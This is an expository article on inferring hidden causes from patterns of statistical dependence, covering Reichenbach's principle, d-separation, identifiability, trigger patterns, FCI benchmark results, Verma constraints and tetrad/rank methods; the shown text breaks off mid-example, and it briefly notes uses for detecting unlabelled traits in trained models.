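# Discovering latent variables from patterns of dependence in data, and what this offers machine learning safety

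## What a latent variable is and what it means to recover one

A latent variable is a quantity that influences data but does not appear in them. Researchers infer it from the dependencies it creates among the recorded, or observed, variables. For example, pupils who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on tests of arithmetic, picture puzzles and recall of word lists, although nobody thinks that a vocabulary score causes an arithmetic score. The natural guess is that something unrecorded influences all four scores. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern of all-positive correlations in 1904 and later attributed it to a single general intelligence, as Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022) recount in *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*.

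Test scores might correlate for reasons other than a single hidden cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts the tests with a set of mediocre thermometers, whose readings rise and fall together because temperature drives them all. Any two tests may draw on some of the same elementary mental processes, and many small overlaps of this kind could produce the correlations without one big cause. Or separate abilities may start out unrelated and help each other grow, an idea known as mutualism. If all the abilities help each other equally, the mutualism model implies the same covariance matrix (the table of how strongly each pair of scores varies together) as a model with one hidden factor that affects every test equally. Testing more pupils, each only once, could not then distinguish the two models.

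Testing the same people twice can help distinguish mutualism, in which abilities strengthen each other, from a common cause. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* used a sample of 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with higher vocabulary scores made larger gains in reasoning, and those with higher reasoning scores made larger gains in vocabulary, which a general factor alone does not predict. This favours mutualism for those two abilities, though a common cause could also contribute.

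The general name for this kind of reasoning is dependency analysis. It means inferring structure from which variables carry information about which others, either on their own or when the values of other variables are known.

### Common causes, and correlations without one

Two variables are dependent when learning the value of one changes the probability of different values of the other. For events A and B, this means that $p(A \text{ and } B)$ differs from $p(A)\,p(B)$. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers to this example. The food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise,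 so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.89% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%.

On nights with tainted food, both actors are ill 64% of the time, which is 0.8 × 0.8. On other nights, both are ill 1% of the time, which is 0.1 × 0.1. Once we know whether the food was tainted, learning that one actor is ill doesn't change the probability that the other is. This is called conditional independence. In Reichenbach's phrase, the food "screens off" one illness from the other.

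According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, published in 1956 after his death, if A and B are dependent, then A causes B, B causes A, or they have common causes. In the last case, holding the common causes fixed makes A and B independent. Most inference to latent variables relies on this principle, but a single correlation never demonstrates a hidden cause, because one can always be posited. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, any classical probability model fits inside a larger one that contains a common cause for every correlation in the original. Stronger conclusions need patterns across several variables, or limits on what the hidden cause may be like.

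Some correlations arise without a common cause or direct causation, most familiarly through selection. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) describes a mechanic who sees only cars that failed to start. Suppose flat batteries and broken starters occur independently, each in 10% of cars. Among the cars in the workshop, a good battery guarantees a broken starter, so the two faults are strongly dependent. Chen and colleagues therefore add selection to Reichenbach's list as a fourth possible explanation. Selection can also hide a correlation. *Retrieving the Baby* (Price, 2026) imagines a clinic that admits only people with a Y chromosome. If two rare diseases both depend on that chromosome, the clinic's records will show no link between them, because the clinic has unknowingly held the common cause fixed. Filtering a dataset before analysing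 it can therefore create correlations or hide them.

Shared time trends are another source of correlation. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen for centuries, so years with high water tend to be years with expensive bread. The philosopher Elliott Sober offered this as a counterexample to Reichenbach's principle, and San Pedro revisits it in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*. The usual reply is that successive years are not independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the correlation in the sample does not reflect a dependence between probabilities. This reply saves the principle, but it would also rule out the theatre troupe as an example. An actor who is ill today will probably be ill tomorrow, so successive days are not independent either.

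Another exception that matters in practice is that variables can be dependent simply because their definitions overlap. If X, Y and Z are independent, the sums X + Y and Y + Z are dependent because both include Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* lists this case among the failures of causal reasoning from probabilities. Two benchmark scores that share some of their questions would be dependent for the same reason.

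### Reading independences off a graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct causal influence, and following the arrows from a node never leads back to it. The troupe's graph has an arrow from the food to each illness. The mechanic's graph has arrows from the battery and the starter to a third variable, whether the car starts.

The Markov condition links such a graph to probabilities. Given its direct causes, each variable is independent of all the others except its own direct and indirect effects. For the troupe this means that the joint distribution splits into a product,

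$$p(\text{food}, \text{lady}, \text{man}) = p(\text{food})\; p(\text{lady} \mid \text{food})\; p(\text{man} \mid \text{food}).$$

In larger graphs it is tedious to derive every implied independence this way, and the rule called d-separation does it by inspection. Trace every path between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point. A variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head is a collider. A set of known variables blocks the path if the path contains

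- a non-collider that belongs to the set, or
- a collider such that neither it nor any of its effects belongs to the set.

If a set of variables blocks every path between two others, it d-separates them, and by the Markov condition they are independent given that set. Knowing about the food blocks the only path between the two illnesses. In contrast, the path between the battery and the starter is blocked until we learn that the car did not start, because "car starts" is a collider.

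The Markov condition lets us infer only independences from a graph. To infer a graph from data, we also need faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Faithfulness fails when effects cancel. Suppose each unit of X raises Y by 2, each unit of Y raises Z by 3, and each unit of X also directly lowers Z by 6. X then affects Z along two routes, but the data show no association between X and Z. In linear models, exact cancellation happens only for a set of parameter values with measure zero, so random parameters would almost never produce it. But people may design a system to cancel effects. A good thermostat, for example, makes indoor temperature nearly independent of the weather by cancelling the weather's effect. Near-cancellation can also be a problem, because guarantees for finite samples often require the relevant associations to stay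 a definite distance from zero (Ni, 2026, *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*).

### Why more data cannot choose between some explanations

Ni uses a running example with three variables,

$$X = \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = bX + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad W = cY + \varepsilon_W,$$

where b and c are not zero and the ε terms are independent noise. This is the chain X → Y → W. X and W are dependent, and they become independent given Y. But d-separation gives precisely the same result for three graphs:

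- the chain, X → Y → W
- the reversed chain, X ← Y ← W
- the fork, X ← Y → W

Y is a non-collider in each of them. When the noise is Gaussian, the match goes beyond independences, since suitable coefficients let each graph produce the very same joint distribution. The graphs still disagree about what would happen if someone stepped in and changed X. In the chain, raising X by one unit raises W by bc on average. In the reversed chain and the fork it does nothing to W. A million more rows of data would pin down the joint distribution more exactly, and all three graphs would go on fitting it equally well. (The collider X → Y ← W does leave a different trace: there X and W are independent at first and become dependent given Y.)

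This is a failure of identifiability, which Ni defines as follows. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the class of models under consideration, $P_M$ the distribution of the observed variables under model M, and $\tau(M)$ whatever we want to know about M. If $M_0$ is the true model, the data identify the target when

$$P_M = P_{M_0} \;\Longrightarrow\; \tau(M) = \tau(M_0) \qquad \text{for every } M \text{ in } \mathcal{M}.$$

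This means that every model in the class that fits the observed distribution gives the same answer. Whether this holds depends on the question and the class, not on sample size. In the Gaussian example, assuming faithfulness and no hidden causes, the data identify whether a direct arrow joins X and W (none does), but not the effect of X on W. Suppose we narrow the class by also assuming that all three noise terms have the same variance. Under the chain, X must then have the smallest variance, since Y has variation from X in addition to its own noise. This lets us recover the order of the variables, and therefore the effect. The data are the same as before, so it is the added assumption that makes the effect identifiable, and recording Y in different units would break that assumption.

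The theatre troupe has the same problem with a hidden variable. Suppose we have only the illness records, which show each actor ill on 17% of nights and both ill on 7.3%. A model in which the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if it is not, exactly reproduces those figures. So does a model with tainted food on 20% of nights and illness probabilities of 0.59 and 0.065. On a night when both actors are ill, the first model puts the probability of tainted food at 0.877 and the second at 0.954. We could not tell which is right however many performances we recorded. A model with no tainted food, in which the leading lady infects the leading man, also fits the records.

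Data usually can't determine everything about a latent variable model, so researchers have weaker standards. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) uses generic identifiability up to label swapping, which means that for almost all parameter values, the observed distribution determines the parameters except for which hidden state gets which name. The troupe example would meet this standard with a third actor at the same table, provided that the food is the only thing connecting the three illnesses and is either tainted or not.

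*Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) relaxes the requirement in another direction. It studies questionnaires with p yes-or-no items, where a few hidden traits drive the answers and the traits may have almost any distribution. Exact identifiability fails for almost every parameter setting, because a change to the trait distribution can offset a small change to the parameters. But as p grows, the disagreement between settings that fit equally well shrinks like $\exp\{-c(\log p)^2\}$, faster than any inverse power of p, so with many items the remaining ambiguity may hardly matter. The result assumes a known curve linking traits to answers. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that with no restriction on either the mapping or the latent distribution, the model is unidentifiable.

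### Detecting, locating and recovering

"Finding a latent variable" can mean quite different achievements, and a method that manages one of them may be no help with another. The goals are:

- **detection**, showing that some hidden cause must exist because no model without one fits
- **location and counting**, working out how many latent variables there are and which observed variables each one affects
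- **recovery of values**, estimating the latent variable for each pupil, night or image

A method can fail even to detect a hidden variable. Ni adds a hidden variable H to the chain, with arrows into both X and Y. X and W are still independent given Y, so a test for conditional independence does not detect H. But a regression of Y on X now gives the true effect b plus a term due to H, so its estimate of the effect is wrong. Even when a method finds evidence of a hidden cause, it may not show what the cause is or what else it affects.

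Recovering a latent variable's values is a separate problem. Even if we know the troupe's probabilities for certain, when two actors fall ill the probability that the food was bad is only 0.877. If four actors ate together, with the same probabilities, and all four fell ill, it would be about 0.998. Recovery improves with more observed variables per latent variable, just as averaging several bad thermometers gives a decent temperature. But we can only average the thermometers if we know which instruments on the shelf are thermometers, so recovering a latent variable's values usually requires locating it first.

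Some ambiguity always remains, but not all of it is harmful. Calling a latent variable "heat" or "variable 3" doesn't change which observed variables it affects. Neither does switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, as long as the strengths of the arrows change to match. People must still work out what variable 3 is and which end of its scale is which, but a handful of known cases is often enough for this.

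Mixing is worse. Suppose two independent skills, verbal V and spatial S, both Gaussian with equal variance, lie behind our four tests. Vocabulary and word recall depend only on V, arithmetic and picture puzzles only on S. Now define

$$A = (V + S)/\sqrt{2}, \qquad B = (V - S)/\sqrt{2}.$$

A and B are also independent and Gaussian, with the same variance as before. We can rewrite all four scores in terms of A and B without changing any covariance, but every test then depends on both latent variables. Ni calls this kind of rotation "more consequential" than renaming or rescaling because it changes the graph. It also misleads anyone who wants to act on the result, since a course in spatial reasoning would change both A and B, and neither corresponds to anything a teacher could change alone.

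This matters for machine learning safety because much supervision relies on labels, and people can label only what they thought of. A model trained on labelled examples may rely on an unrecorded variable that happens to predict the labels. It may also learn a trait that no overseer was looking for, such as a habit of the people or programs that wrote its training text. Such variables can still leave dependencies in the data, in the model's internal activations or in its behaviour, and dependency analysis is attractive because it does not need a list of candidate variables in advance. Detecting a variable may be enough to raise an alarm and delay a release. To remove it from the model, engineers need to separate it from other variables, since suppressing a mixture would also suppress something they wanted to keep.

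## Independence patterns that only a hidden cause can explain

We cannot tell from records of two actors' illnesses whether tainted food made both of them sick or one infected the other. Suppose each actor also has a child at home who sometimes passes an illness to that parent, and the two children never meet. Adding the children's health to the records can settle the question. Let W be the health of the leading man's child, X the leading man's health, Y the leading lady's and Z her child's. If the man infects the lady, his child's illnesses will reach her through him, so W and Y will be dependent. If she infects him, Z and X will be dependent. If tainted food is the only link between the actors, X and Y will still be dependent, but W will be independent of Y, and Z will be independent of X.

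The graph for the shared restaurant is

$$W \to X \leftarrow H \to Y \leftarrow Z,$$

where H is the food, which nobody recorded. No causal graph on W, X, Y and Z alone implies the same independences. To see why, first work out which pairs need an arrow. In a graph without hidden variables, two variables with no arrow between them are independent given some set of the others. W and X stay dependent whatever else we condition on, and so do X and Y, and Y and Z, so each of these pairs needs an arrow. The other three pairs are independent outright, so by faithfulness they have none. That leaves a line, W – X – Y – Z, with the directions still to fill in.

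W and Y are independent when we condition on nothing, so something must block the path between them. Only a collider at X can do that, which requires an arrow from Y into X. By the same argument, the independence of Z and X makes Y a collider, which contradicts the first result because it requires the arrow to point from X into Y instead.

Infection between the actors can't explain the pattern, since both children's illnesses would then reach both actors. Selection can't explain it either. If the theatre kept records only for nights when at least one actor was ill, X and Y would become dependent, but so would W and Y. A graph with extra arrows could still reproduce the data if its effects cancelled exactly, but faithfulness rules this out.

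### An exhaustive search for such patterns

Zhang, Korb and colleagues (2016), in *Latent Variable Discovery Using Dependency Patterns*, call a pattern like this a trigger, meaning that some graph with a hidden common cause implies it and no graph on the observed variables alone does. To find every trigger among small sets of variables, their program listed all causal graphs of a given size, counting graphs that differ only in variable names as one. It used d-separation to find which pairs of variables are dependent in each graph, given each possible set of the others. It then did the same for graphs in which two of the observed variables share a hidden cause, and kept the patterns that matched no graph in the first list. Zhang (2021), in *Discovering and Learning Causal Bayesian Models with Latent Variables*, later extended the search to six variables, which took about 12 days of computing.

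| Observed variables | Graphs with no isolated variable | Triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 2 |
| 5 | 268 | 57 |
| 6 | 5,667 | 2,525 |

Three variables are too few because the argument works only with an outside influence on each side. Without Z, the graph W → X ← Y fits the troupe's records.

One of the two four-variable triggers is the troupe's graph. The other adds an arrow between W and Z, as when one child infects the other. W and Y are then dependent but become independent given Z, X and Z are independent given W, and the same contradiction arises over the arrow between X and Y. Every trigger with five or six variables contains one of these two, so in practice a program can look for these two in sets of four variables. The search allowed only one hidden variable at a time. Zhang cites earlier work that allowed several and found six such patterns for four variables, and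 still none for three.

### The FCI algorithm and how to read its output

A search for triggers compares whole patterns. The standard algorithm, Fast Causal Inference or FCI, instead builds a graph piece by piece. Peter Spirtes and colleagues developed it in the 1990s. It works as follows:

1. Join every pair of variables with an edge.
2. Test each joined pair for independence, first on its own, then given one neighbouring variable, then given two, and so on. As soon as a test finds independence, delete the edge and note which variables separated the pair.
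3. Put a circle, meaning "unknown", at both ends of every remaining edge. Wherever A – B – C is a path and no edge joins A to C, look up the set that separated A from C. If B is not in it, B is a collider, so replace the circles at B with arrowheads.
4. Search further afield for separating sets. With hidden causes about, two variables may stay dependent given any of their neighbours but become independent given more distant variables. The arrowheads from step 3 narrow down which distant variables to try. Delete any edge that fails a test, then redo step 3.
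5. Apply orientation rules until nothing changes. For example, if an arrowhead points from A into B, B is not a collider between A and C, and no edge joins A to C, then the other edge must run B → C.

As Ni notes, a set of rules published in 2008 is enough to fill in every mark that the independences determine.

For the troupe, step 2 deletes the edges W – Y, W – Z and X – Z without conditioning on anything. Step 3 then puts arrowheads at X, because separating W from Y did not require conditioning on X, and at Y, because separating X from Z did not require conditioning on Y. The remaining steps change nothing, and the output is W o→ X ↔ Y ←o Z.

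This output is a partial ancestral graph, which summarises all the causal graphs, with any number of hidden variables, that imply the same independences among the observed variables. An arrowhead at B means that B is not a cause, even indirectly, of the variable at the other end of the edge in any of those graphs. A tail at B means that B is a direct or indirect cause of that variable in all of them. A circle at B means that B is a cause in some of the graphs but not in others.

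| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, directly or through other variables |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other, and they share a hidden cause |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A; A may cause B, or they may share a hidden cause, or both |
| A o–o B | The data leave the direction and any hidden cause open |
| A — B | Both influence which cases enter the data (selection) |

The double-headed arrow between X and Y therefore means that they share a hidden cause. If three variables have double-headed arrows between every pair, though, the graph does not show whether one hidden cause affects all three or each pair has its own. The graph also gives no estimate of a hidden variable's values, so we would not learn which nights the food was bad.

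Two variables can also share a hidden cause without a double-headed arrow between them. If A causes B and they also share a hidden cause, a correct partial ancestral graph never joins them with a double-headed arrow, because an arrowhead at A would mean that A does not cause B. The edge is instead a one-way arrow or has circles at one or both ends. In simulated data from *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026), one variable also influenced the other in nearly half of the pairs with a hidden common cause (493 of 1,039).

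FCI does worst on data like the test scores that started the study of latent variables. Suppose general intelligence is the only common cause of pupils' scores on four tests. Every pair of scores is then dependent given any of the others, so FCI removes no edges, finds no colliders and returns all six edges with a circle at each end. Methods that use constraints on the rank of the covariance matrix do much better on such data.

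### How often it works

Zhang and colleagues also tested FCI on 6,318 simulated datasets with four or five observed variables, each with two or three possible values. The datasets had 100, 1,000 or 10,000 cases, and the arrows in the underlying graphs were weak, medium or strong. Of these datasets, 1,062 had a hidden common cause, always in a trigger pattern, so unlimited data would have revealed every one.

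FCI found 235 of these, a recall of 0.22. It also reported hidden causes in 981 datasets that had none, so its precision, the share of its positive answers that were right, was only 0.19. The older PC algorithm did about as well, with a precision of 0.22 and a recall of 0.21. It assumes that there are no hidden causes but can produce double-headed arrows when its tests conflict.

Zhang and colleagues then built Trigger-PC, which reports a hidden cause only if the results of all the independence tests match a trigger exactly. Its precision was 0.91 and its recall 0.03. The precision rests on just 33 positive answers, of which 30 were right. Its overall accuracy of 0.84 sounds respectable, but a program that always answered "no latent variable" would have scored 0.83. Trigger-PC beat that program by 27 datasets out of 6,318. FCI's accuracy was 0.71, so by this measure it was worse than not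 looking. (The measure treats a missed cause and a false alarm as equally bad, which few users would.)

When Zhang repeated the comparison with separate datasets for tuning and testing, Trigger-PC's precision fell to 0.62 and its recall rose to 0.065, while FCI's scores hardly changed.

The averages hide large differences between conditions. These are FCI's results with five observed variables that each take three values:

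| Arrows | Cases | Hidden causes found, of 57 | False alarms, of 268 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 6 | 82 |
| Strong | 1,000 | 26 | 59 |
| Strong | 10,000 | 51 | 16 |
| Weak | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| Weak | 1,000 | 1 | 80 |
| Weak | 10,000 | 8 | 138 |

FCI performs roughly as the theory predicts when influences are strong and data is plentiful, but with weak influences, more data produced more false alarms, at least up to 10,000 cases.

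Newer tests on larger graphs are not much more encouraging. Blöbaum and colleagues compared FCI with FoundCause, a neural network they had trained on simulated datasets to output causal graphs. They scored how well each method identified pairs of variables that share a hidden cause. On new simulated data, FCI had a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.13. On five semi-synthetic networks, where they hid 15% of the variables, favouring those with many effects, the figures were 0.48 and 0.14. On 14 benchmark datasets with a random 15% of variables hidden, precision dropped to 0.065. Only 1.9% of the pairs there had a hidden common cause, so even a modest false positive rate would produce far more false positives than true ones. FoundCause did better than FCI on the simulated data and worse on the five networks, and it also scored poorly on the benchmarks.

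Their control experiment is more worrying than the scores. They ran both methods on the benchmark tables with the common causes put back in as ordinary columns. A double-headed arrow should then disappear, because the cause is no longer hidden. FCI put double-headed arrows on 5.0% of pairs with the causes visible and 5.4% with them hidden, and it marked almost the same share of the relevant pairs in both cases. On these datasets, a double-headed arrow was at most evidence of a common cause, whether hidden or visible. However, FCI used a test designed for linear Gaussian data throughout, even on tables of categories, and a better-suited test might have done better.

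Overall accuracy scores can hide this weakness, because a method can score well on the graph as a whole without detecting any hidden causes. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes, 2025) includes a deliberately crude method called LV-Dumb, which fits a graph without hidden variables and converts it into a partial ancestral graph, so it can never output a double-headed arrow. In the paper's simulations, LV-Dumb still often matched or beat the accuracy of more principled methods.

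### Weak dependences and near-cancellations

The false alarms arise when a test misses a weak correlation. Suppose there is no hidden cause and the true graph is W → X → Y ← Z, so the leading man infects the leading lady. If the variables are Gaussian and the correlations between W and X and between X and Y are both 0.3, the correlation between W and Y is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With 100 cases, a test at the usual 5% level detects a correlation of 0.3 about 86% of the time, but one of 0.09 only about 14% of the time. FCI will therefore usually conclude that W and Y are independent and delete their edge. Because it separated them without conditioning on X, step 3 wrongly makes X a collider. It also makes Y a collider, correctly, and the resulting edge X ↔ Y indicates a hidden cause that does not exist.

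This probably explains why false alarms rose with sample size when arrows were weak. At 100 cases, the tests detected almost nothing, so there were few edges to orient. At 10,000 cases, they detected the direct links but still missed many of the weaker dependences between variables further apart.

It also helps explain Trigger-PC's results. In a real trigger, W and Y become dependent given X, because X is a collider. In the chain they are independent given X, so the pattern does not match and Trigger-PC does not report a trigger. But a match requires 24 correct test results for four variables and 80 for five. If each result were right 97% of the time and errors were independent, all 80 would be right only 9% of the time.

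Weak dependence can also arise when every individual influence is strong. In the earlier example of cancelling effects, X raises Y by 2, Y raises Z by 3, and X directly lowers Z by 6. If X instead lowered Z by 5.9, faithfulness would hold and X would have a total effect of 0.1 on Z. But if X and the noise terms all have variance 1, the correlation between X and Z is only about 0.03, and a test with 1,000 cases will miss it about 83% of the time. When the test misses it, FCI would delete the edge between X and Z and reverse the arrow from Y to Z, because Y would look like a collider.

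Random coefficients would almost never cancel exactly, but they can easily come close. Ramsey and colleagues call this "almost unfaithfulness" and warn that it can be common. They also point out that FCI tries many conditioning sets for each pair of variables and deletes the edge as soon as the pair appears independent given one of them, so every extra set is another chance to delete a true edge by mistake. They address this by using a fitted graph to choose a small number of tests to run.

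Changing the test's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026), a false finding of dependence leaves a spurious edge, while a missed dependence removes a true edge and can give other edges the wrong direction. Tests also lose power as the conditioning set grows. Conditioning on three yes-or-no variables, for instance, splits the data into eight groups, some of which may be nearly empty.

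### Constraints that independence tests miss

Even perfect independence tests would miss some of the information in the data. A graph with hidden variables may also impose equalities and inequalities that are not conditional independences, as *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (2013) explains. The best-known equality is the Verma constraint, which James Robins noted in 1986 and Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl later derived. In the chain A → B → C → D, with a hidden H that affects both B and D, the only independence among the observed variables is between A and C given B. A graph that keeps the chain but replaces H with the arrows A → D and B → D also has only this independence, so FCI cannot distinguish the two graphs.

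But the hidden-variable graph implies something more. Its joint distribution factorises as

$$p(b,c,d \mid a) = \sum_h p(h)\,p(b \mid a,h)\,p(c \mid b)\,p(d \mid c,h).$$

The left-hand side also equals $p(b \mid a)\,p(c \mid b)\,p(d \mid a,b,c)$. Divide both sides by $p(c \mid b)$ and sum over b, and we get

$$\sum_b p(b \mid a)\,p(d \mid a,b,c) = \sum_h p(h)\,p(d \mid c,h).$$

The right-hand side does not contain a, so the left-hand side must be the same for every value of A. The left-hand side is the distribution D would have if someone set C by hand, which would cut the only route by which A influences D. The Verma constraint is thus an independence between A and D under that intervention, and we can check it in data from the undisturbed system.

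For example, suppose A and H are fair coins. B copies H if A = 1 and is 0 otherwise. C equals B with probability 0.9 and is the opposite of B otherwise. D is 1 if exactly one of H and C is 1. Among cases with C = 0, the probability that D = 1 is 0.1 when A = 1 and 0.5 when A = 0, so A and D look strongly related. But the weighted sum is 0.5 for both values of A. If there were a direct arrow from A to D, the sums for the two values of A would generally differ.

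For discrete variables, ordinary independences and generalised ones of this kind are the only equalities that a hidden-variable graph imposes, according to *Deriving Complete Constraints in Hidden Variable Models* (2026). In *Parameter and Structure Learning in Nested Markov Models*, Shpitser, Richardson and colleagues (2012) built a graph search that uses these equalities, and *Toward a Semiparametric Efficiency Theory under Equality Constraints in Nested Markov Models* (2026) reports new tests based on subsampling. The shortage of data still affects these tests. In the coin example, cases with A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0 make up one row in forty but carry half the weight in the sum for A = 1.

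Inequalities can show how many observed variables a hidden cause affects. Suppose three actors each fall ill on half of all nights and never infect one another. Each pair shares a dish that the third actor does not eat, and the three dishes go bad independently. The three actors then cannot always fall ill on the same nights. Given the state of the dish that the first two share, their illnesses are independent, so they can agree every time only if that dish alone determines whether the first actor is ill. By the same reasoning, the dish that the first and third actors share must determine it too. But those two dishes are independent, so the first actor would have to be ill either every night or never, which contradicts the assumption that he is ill on half of them.

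The limit applies well short of perfect agreement. For any three yes-or-no variables whose only links are pairwise hidden causes of this kind, applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality twice gives

$$P(\text{all three are 1}) \le \sqrt{P(A=1)\,P(B=1)\,P(C=1)}.$$

For the three actors, the right-hand side is about 0.354. The same bound holds for nights when all three are well, so they can be in the same state on at most 71% of nights. If they are in the same state on 90% of nights, and we can rule out infection and selection, some hidden cause must affect all three. FCI would return three edges with circles at every end whether the actors were in the same state on 60% or 90% of nights.

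## Low-rank patterns that count and locate hidden causes

When one hidden cause drives pupils' scores on four tests, FCI finds no conditional independences among the scores to work with. But a single cause also restricts how the covariances relate to one another. In Spearman's model, each score is a multiple of one latent variable plus noise,

$$X_i = \lambda_i L + \varepsilon_i,$$

where the noise terms are independent of L and of one another. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ is the test's loading. If L has variance 1, the covariance of two tests is $\sigma_{ij} = \lambda_i\lambda_j$. Multiplying the six covariances in pairs gives

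$$\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34} = \sigma_{13}\sigma_{24} = \sigma_{14}\sigma_{23} = \lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3\lambda_4.$$

These equalities are the tetrad constraints. Suppose the tests are vocabulary, word recall, arithmetic and picture puzzles, each with variance 1, and with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 respectively. All three products are then 0.3024. Suppose instead that the first two tests measure verbal skill, the last two measure spatial skill, and the two skills have a correlation of 0.5. The loadings stay the same, but every covariance between a verbal and a spatial test halves.

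| Product | One latent variable | Two, correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34}$ | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024 | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024 |
| $\sigma_{13}\sigma_{24}$ | 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024 | 0.315 × 0.24 = 0.0756 |
| $\sigma_{14}\sigma_{23}$ | 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024 | 0.27 × 0.28 = 0.0756 |

The product that stays high shows which tests belong together. The correlations are all positive whether there is one skill or two, so we could not have distinguished the two cases from their signs alone.

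Three tests would not be enough, because they give only three covariances to fit with three loadings. We can nearly always find loadings that fit, using $\lambda_1^2 = \sigma_{12}\sigma_{13}/\sigma_{23}$ and the matching formulas for $\lambda_2^2$ and $\lambda_3^2$.

Equal products do not show that the common cause is hidden. If vocabulary directly caused the other three scores, the tetrad constraints would also hold, but those three scores would be independent given vocabulary. In the one-factor example, word recall and arithmetic still have a covariance of 0.56 − 0.72 × 0.63 = 0.106 after we control for vocabulary. A graph with arrows between all four tests and no hidden variable can reproduce any covariances, including these, but it yields equal products only if its coefficients happen to have exactly the right values. Ruling out that graph requires rank faithfulness, the assumption that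 such equalities come from the graph and not from a coincidence among the coefficients.

### Ranks and treks

The covariances between the two verbal tests and the two spatial tests form a matrix with rows (0.315, 0.27) and (0.28, 0.24). The first row is 1.125 times the second, so the matrix has rank 1. This is the same condition as $\sigma_{13}\sigma_{24} = \sigma_{14}\sigma_{23}$. The covariances of vocabulary and arithmetic with word recall and picture puzzles form a matrix with rows (0.72, 0.27) and (0.28, 0.42). These rows are not proportional, so the rank is 2.

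The same idea works for any number of latent variables. If k of them carry all the dependence between two groups of observed variables, A and B, the covariances between the groups are

$$\Sigma_{A,B} = \Lambda_A\,\Phi\,\Lambda_B^{\top},$$

where $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$ hold the loadings and $\Phi$ is the k × k covariance matrix of the latent variables. The rank of this product cannot exceed k. To learn anything from that limit, we need more than k variables in each group, since a matrix with only k rows could not have a higher rank anyway.

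*Trek Separation for Gaussian Graphical Models* (Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma, 2010) gives the exact rule for linear Gaussian models on any causal graph. A trek between two variables X and Y starts at a common source and follows arrows along one path to X and along another to Y. Either path may have length zero, so a directed chain from X to Y is also a trek. The covariance of X and Y is a sum over all treks between them, and each trek contributes the product of its arrow strengths and the noise variance at its source.

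To separate A from B, choose one set of variables, $C_A$, to block paths on A's side of the treks, and another, $C_B$, to block paths on B's side. If every trek meets a block on the appropriate side, the pair t-separates A from B. Then

$$\operatorname{rank}(\Sigma_{A,B}) \le \min\big(|C_A| + |C_B|\big),$$

where the minimum is over all pairs that t-separate A from B, and equality holds except for a set of coefficients with measure zero. The blocking variables do not have to be observed, which is why ranks give information about latent variables that independence tests miss. Conditional independence is a special case: A and B are independent given C exactly when the covariance matrix between $A \cup C$ and $B \cup C$ has rank $|C|$.

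The rank can exceed the number of direct causes that the two groups share. Suppose C affects every test in both groups, L affects C and the tests in A, and R affects C and the tests in B. C is the only direct cause common to both groups, but the rank is 2. L also affects B through C, and R also affects A through C, so C has to be in both blocking sets. Sullivant and colleagues call such graphs spiders.

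### From test scores to a graph of skills

In *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models*, Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2006) used these constraints to build a two-stage search. The first stage groups observed variables by their latent cause, and the second looks for causal relations among the latent variables. In *Causal Clustering for 1-Factor Measurement Models*, Kummerfeld and Ramsey (2016) presented a later method for the first stage, called Find One Factor Clusters (FOFC). FOFC looks for pure indicators, which are observed variables that each have a single latent parent and no direct links to other observed variables.

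Suppose there are nine tests, three each for verbal, numerical and spatial skill. Verbal skill influences numerical skill, which influences spatial skill. FOFC proceeds as follows:

1. Take every set of three tests and add each of the other six in turn. Keep the triple only if all three tetrad products agree in every resulting set of four.
2. Enlarge each surviving triple. A new test may join a cluster if it forms a surviving triple with every pair of tests already there.
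3. Keep the largest cluster, discard any that overlap with it, and repeat with those that remain.

The three verbal tests pass step 1 because, whichever fourth test is added, verbal skill alone separates any two of the four from the other two. Two verbal tests and a numerical test also pass when the third verbal test is added, but they fail when a second numerical test is added, because the products then differ as they did in the two-skill example.

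The second stage needs to know whether verbal and spatial skill are independent given numerical skill, although nobody recorded any of the three. Put one verbal and one numerical test in group A, and one spatial test and a different numerical test in group B. If every loading is 0.8 and the correlations between skills are 0.5 (verbal and numerical), 0.6 (numerical and spatial) and 0.3 (verbal and spatial), the covariances are

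$$\Sigma_{A,B} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.192 & 0.32 \\ 0.384 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

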